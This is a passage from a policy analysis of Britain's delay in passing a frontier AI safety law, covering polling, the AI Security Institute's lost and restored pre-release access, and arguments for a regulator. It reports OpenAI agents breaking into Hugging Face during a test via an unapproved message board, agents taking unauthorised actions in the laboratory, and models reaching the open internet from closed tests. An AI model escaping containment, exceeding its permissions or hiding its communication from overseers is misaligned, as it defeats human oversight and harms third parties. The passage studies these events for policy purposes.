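Diffusion is wrong to present its 85% as the latest point in a trend that "has been climbing consistently for years", after the 62% and the 72%. The earlier figures count people who said laws would make them more comfortable, while the 85% counts people who chose stronger laws over voluntary guidelines. The percentage might therefore have risen without any change in opinion.

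Other comparisons have similar faults. A YouGov poll for ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) found that 60% of respondents thought policy should prevent superintelligent AI. The same share supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2025, but the questions were worded differently. YouGov (2023) repeated a question about the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% had chosen robots or AI in 2016, and by 2023 YouGov reported a sudden ten-point rise, but this rise also came before Labour took office.

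The polls indicate only that demand for regulation was already high when Labour won and was still high at the end of 2025. Worry about AI grew later, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared in September 2026 during a week of public warnings about the technology. On 2 October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five were not fans of the large AI companies. Both appeared after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither headline finding was about a law.

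Later that month, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the public used AI every week despite their concerns. Kyle argued, as did Liam Byrne's committee, that people would not adopt AI unless they could trust it. Millions have adopted it without trusting it, so the economic case for a safety law is probably weaker than either suggested.

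## Was postponing the law prudent, or did it cost safety?

Postponing the law was easier to defend in early 2025 than in the autumn of 2026. In September 2026 AISI lost early access to a major American model, although Britain had passed no law that could have deterred the developer from granting it. But the narrow bill that Peter Kyle planned would have done little about that loss of access, or about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so the delay probably reduced safety less than campaigners suggest.

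The cases for and against waiting each have four main premises. The table gives a reply to each premise and a judgement on whether the evidence supports it.

| Case | Premise | Reply | Does the evidence support the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For waiting | Britain cannot bind foreign developers alone | It can set conditions on what they sell in Britain | Partly |
| For waiting | A legal duty could cost Britain early access to models | AISI lost access without one | Not shown either way |
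| For waiting | Early rules age badly | A duty to submit models need not specify the tests | Yes for detailed rules, less so for a duty to submit |
| For waiting | Voluntary testing was working | Nobody had to act on the results | Yes for finding dangers, until September 2026 |
| Against waiting | Companies can withdraw their cooperation | Diplomacy restored it within weeks | Yes |
| Against waiting | Nobody must report incidents to the British government | The narrow bill had no known reporting duty | Yes, but the bill might not have helped |
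| Against waiting | Britain lost bargaining power | Blocking American models would hurt Britain too | Weakly |
| Against waiting | Parliament lost time | A slow bill might have missed the events of 2026 anyway | Yes |

### How AISI lost early access and got it back

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut Britain off from American models at very short notice. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved users. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for every customer because complying in any other way was too awkward. In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer said the company had less than 90 minutes' notice.

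American companies suffered too. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported that more than 50 cyber security leaders had signed a letter arguing that the restrictions hampered defence against attacks. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

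AISI had at least tested both models before they were launched, but it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations had received the model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

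AISI exists to examine models like this one. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released. It also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic faced no penalty for leaving AISI out, because no British law required it to show the institute anything.

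On 24 September Politico reported a possible explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first. An official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

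Anthropic had not explained its decision, so it isn't certain that the request caused it. The official's account is also hard to reconcile with AISI's pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which launched at about the same time as Mythos 5.1. The US government may have already finished its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

Britain risked having to rely on tests it could not see. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears that only the US government would review frontier models. The Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and American organisations on both the left and the right were asking to read it.

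The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, after weeks of British diplomacy. Supporters of waiting can point out that AISI regained its access within six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 launch, without a law that might have hardened Washington's position. But the episode also confirmed that cooperation can be withdrawn. AISI needed the company's consent and the US government's tolerance, and Britain controlled neither. Developers could now share models with AISI without running afoul of the administration, according to The Straits Times, but they still did not have to.

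### What a British statute would have changed

If Parliament had already required developers to submit frontier models to AISI before release, with a fine for refusing, Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain as well as a request from the White House. A company that wanted to work with AISI could then have told the White House that British law required it to, which it could not do under the voluntary arrangement.

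American companies have treated these requests as more than suggestions, however. In June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the administration had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed. By August the government was deciding who could join the companies' early access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but sources who spoke to CNBC disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

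The US government can also follow a request with an order, as it did with Anthropic in June. A modest British fine would be a much smaller worry, and the company might just pay it.

A British duty would be even weaker against an American order. The June order covered all foreign nationals, which on its face would include AISI's British staff. An American company could not obey both that order and a British duty to share a model with them. It would almost certainly obey its own government, and Britain would have to punish it or let it off. A fair statute would probably make an exception for such conflicts, but then the duty would not apply when the American government was most determined to keep a model from AISI.

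Requiring AISI to test a model before it is sold in the UK would avoid much of this conflict, because a company could obey both governments by delaying its British release. The White House had asked for American tests to come first, not for a permanent ban on British ones. Anthropic could have waited for the US government to finish, given the model to AISI, and then begun selling it in Britain.

The condition would still not have affected Mythos 5.1 itself, because Anthropic offered that model only to a set of American organisations. But on the same day it released Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, for general use. If AISI had not tested Fable 5.1 either, Anthropic would have had to keep it out of Britain, perhaps for the 40 days until the reversal became public. British customers would not have been exposed to an untested product, but they would also have gone without one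 of the best models available, which is the loss Jonathan Reynolds fears.

A sale condition also does not guarantee AISI time to prepare, which is the main benefit of early access. After AISI tested Mythos and Fable, the government and the National Cyber Security Centre advised British companies and regulators on their defences. Somebody abroad could use Mythos 5.1 against a British hospital even if Anthropic did not sell it in Britain, and AISI would have had no earlier warning.

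Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 launch that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. He was right that AISI had no legal power to require testing. But a statute would have helped most if the company was cooperative, the American request was informal and the product was meant for British customers, and much less against a determined US government.

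The European Union's experience is also a reason for caution. Its AI Act rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. The next month its cyber security agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1. AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its June launch, though it had no legal power. The comparison is rough because ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, but binding rules clearly had not given the EU earlier access than the UK.

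### Would a law have driven models away?

Reynolds and other opponents of a law worry about losing access to models altogether. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has the best figures on this. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for models that were released later in Europe than in the United States, or never released there, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

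The researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK (roughly 26) and 11% in the EU (roughly 41). Of the 68 cases, they tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video seemed to face greater barriers than those that handled text.

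Since Britain had no frontier AI law in those years, the 7% cannot show what a compulsory testing law would have done. The EU figure cannot show this either, because the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model, and Figueiredo (2026) reported the same in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*.

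The study does give opponents of a law some support. Companies sometimes hold products back because of European law, and a frontier act would be one more law for them to consider. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company might care less about losing it.

But Britain and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws and different rates of delay. GovAI thought this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, the delay caused by a British testing duty would depend heavily on how ministers wrote it. A duty that set a deadline for AISI to finish its tests might delay a developer by a few weeks, while a vague duty to prove a model safe could delay it far longer.

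Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held first place, though developers there could build on it immediately. Meta's releases were delayed most often, about 15% of them in Britain and 26% in the EU. Delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either market.

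Smith was therefore right that regulation had slowed British access. But GovAI, citing the export controls on Fable and Mythos, suggested that American national security concerns might now be the greater barrier.

The study also counted releases to customers, not to government testers, so it doesn't address a fear that Constantin reported among officials, that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. The only real evidence on that point is the events of September, which show that AISI could lose access without a regulator, but not that a regulator would be harmless.

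### How well did voluntary testing work?

Ministers could fairly claim in 2025 that voluntary testing was finding real problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credited both institutes with identifying vulnerabilities and improving the company's wider approach to security, and reported that government testers did better work when they had deeper access. This is the company's own account, but AISI's published results fit it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory.

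It is harder to tell how many models AISI saw. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing. There may be good commercial or security reasons for that, but it meant Parliament could not check whether the voluntary arrangement covered all the leading developers.

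The greater weakness was in what the government could do after a test. Another MP asked that month how it could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan mentioned the Procurement Act, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and laws that protect against chemical and biological incidents. He named no power to stop a company releasing the model to everyone else.

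In June, a peer told the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including flaws that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this and replied that the government had given companies advice. The exchange doesn't establish whether Anthropic fixed the flaws first, so it doesn't prove that the company ignored AISI. But if it had, ministers would have had no legal power to stop the launch.

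As far as is known, Kyle's bill would not have let ministers stop a launch either. If it had passed in 2025, they might have had a firmer right to test Fable 5, but they would still have had to rely on Anthropic to respond to the results.

Some critics expect voluntary testing to do more than it was designed for. In a Commons exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. That is a reason to regulate such images. But AISI mainly studies weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and Dodds did not say that it had tested Grok for sexualised images.

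### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had communicated through an unapproved message board, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

The narrow bill would probably not have covered the break-in. As far as its design is known, it would have required companies to submit models as a release approached, but the agents broke in during a test. Kyle had also not mentioned a duty to report incidents.

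A lawyer could still have argued that the bill applied, because it would have made the Seoul commitments binding, and those cover development as well as release. The lawyer would have had to show that OpenAI had crossed a limit it had set for itself. Both companies are also based in the United States, so Parliament would have needed to extend the duty to tests abroad.

Existing foreign laws are not much better suited to the case. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. California's SB 53 includes a duty to report certain safety incidents and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all. OpenAI is based in California, but a duty to report incidents afterwards could not have stopped its agents.

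A broader British law could also have made it a condition of selling a model in Britain that the developer report serious incidents wherever they happen and let AISI inspect the records. AISI might then have found out how the agents had escaped and warned other companies, even if the whole incident took place in America.

Companies already publish some information voluntarily. In September Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. It said its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in three incidents. But outsiders have trouble checking such accounts. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, told Anthropic that nobody else could evaluate the claim about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

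Even the Trump administration moved towards compulsory reporting that autumn, when its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. Three days later Narayan told Parliament that Britain was considering how near misses could be identified and reported. By then, therefore, a British reporting duty would have been much less provocative than it might have seemed in early 2025.

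### Do early rules age badly?

Supporters of waiting can also cite the Hugging Face case. A bill written in late 2024 to have models tested before release would have looked out of date within two years, because by then agents were causing harm during the developers' own tests, and it would have needed amending almost as soon as it came into force.

The EU has had this trouble on a larger scale. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to make its draft AI Act cover generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It later postponed part of the Act by 16 months. In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, the researcher Trein described the EU's system as so cumbersome and politically difficult that it was hard to adjust in response to new evidence.

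These are good reasons to avoid a large, detailed law, but the narrow bill was small. Parliament could have required companies to submit their models and left AISI to choose the tests and change them as often as it liked. According to the study that Trein discussed, the laws of American states leave more room for adaptation. California's SB 53, for example, took effect within four months of the governor signing it.

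Waiting for better knowledge also makes sense only if someone uses the time to improve the rules. British ministers learned more about AI while they waited, largely thanks to AISI, but they published no proposals for frontier developers, so businesses and researchers had no official plan to comment on.

### Ritchie's case for regulating the models themselves

Oli Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote the policy history *From Turing to Tomorrow*, has made one of the fullest arguments for acting without waiting for an international agreement. He proposes keeping the existing regulation of AI's uses and adding a regulator for the largest models, which would have to be tested before release.

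Ritchie's first reason is efficiency. If a model should resist prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, the government can ask the developer to deal with this once, or ask the thousands of businesses that use the model, which lack the expertise and control to do it. He compares this with road safety, where the law regulates how people drive but also requires manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

He also argues that only developers can prevent some harms, such as a model starting sexual conversations with children, helping someone hack a bank, or escaping human control. Regulators of AI's uses can respond to some of the consequences, but they cannot redesign the model. This is a strong answer to ministers who say AI should be regulated at the point of use.

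Ritchie takes seriously the fear that a regulator would make companies less open with AISI. He would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit the information they could share, as he says Britain already does in financial services. He points out that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition regulator or Ofcom.

He is just as worried about relying on companies' goodwill. If AISI tells a company about a new danger and the company doesn't act, it might later face a negligence claim, so it could become less willing to submit its models as they grow more dangerous. He warned that a voluntary system might seem to work in good times and then "fail when we need it most". AISI did lose access that September, but the known pressure came from the White House and had nothing to do with negligence claims.

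The strongest reply to Ritchie is that Britain is safer with early access to dangerous models than without it. If somebody used an American model to create a new virus, the virus would cross the border whatever British law said, and if Britain had banned the model, it couldn't use it to help find a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this argument, but thinks it works best where defence is easier than attack. He argues that it is much easier to make a killer virus than to stop one, so access to the model might not help Britain much, and could make things worse if British criminals used it too.

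That answer is less convincing for cyber security, where many of the dangers of 2026 appeared. A government with early access to a model can find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers find them, as British teams had already done in hundreds of code repositories. If a law kept a new model out of Britain for two months, attackers elsewhere could use it in that time to look for flaws that British defenders had not yet found. Ritchie's case would be stronger if the regulator could give AISI and government defenders access to a model while still withholding it from the public.

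Ritchie's argument about bargaining power has a similar problem. He says a regulator "needn't automatically block our access" to models, but would give Britain more choice and therefore more influence over companies and other governments. That influence would come from the threat to block, which companies would take seriously only if they believed Britain could do without their models. A British regulator also couldn't have restored Fable 5 after the US government cut it off, the episode Ritchie uses to show that Britain lacked control.

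Other evidence on bargaining power is mixed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued in September that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see British-led testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". A compulsory testing law would presumably have irritated the US government more than AISI's voluntary work did.

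Yet America also has something to lose. In an August letter (US Senate, 2026), senators warned that sudden disruptions to access could push foreign companies and governments towards Chinese models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so American developers also lose something when they avoid it. Britain had both advantages without a law, and there is little evidence that a law would have added to them.

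### What was the lost time worth?

Even a prompt bill might barely have been ready for the events of 2026. If Kyle had opened his consultation at the start of September 2024 and replied within 24 weeks, he could have introduced a bill in March 2025. The Cyber Bill was still not law after nearly thirteen months. At that pace, Kyle's bill would not have passed before April 2026, which would have left less than five months to write the secondary legislation before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. A short bill with support from other parties could have moved faster, but a bill introduced at the end of 2025, the latest date consistent with most reports of Kyle's promise, would almost certainly have come too late.

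The missed consultation in 2024 probably mattered more to Britain's position in September 2026 than all the later delays. The later delays will matter more from 2027, when Britain could have had a working law to amend. Parliament can usually add a reporting duty or a new power to an existing act more easily than it can create a regulatory system, and the regulator would by then have had some experience.

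A short pause in early 2025 was reasonable. Trump had just taken office, nobody knew how he would treat foreign rules, and AISI was doing useful work without a statute. That argument became much weaker after June 2026, when the US government cut off British users even though Britain had not regulated the company. Ministers still had good reason to word a law carefully, especially any power to block a model that British defenders needed, but they had much less reason to avoid a consultation. It would have imposed no duties on American companies, and ministers could have tested the fear of losing access by asking those companies what they would do.
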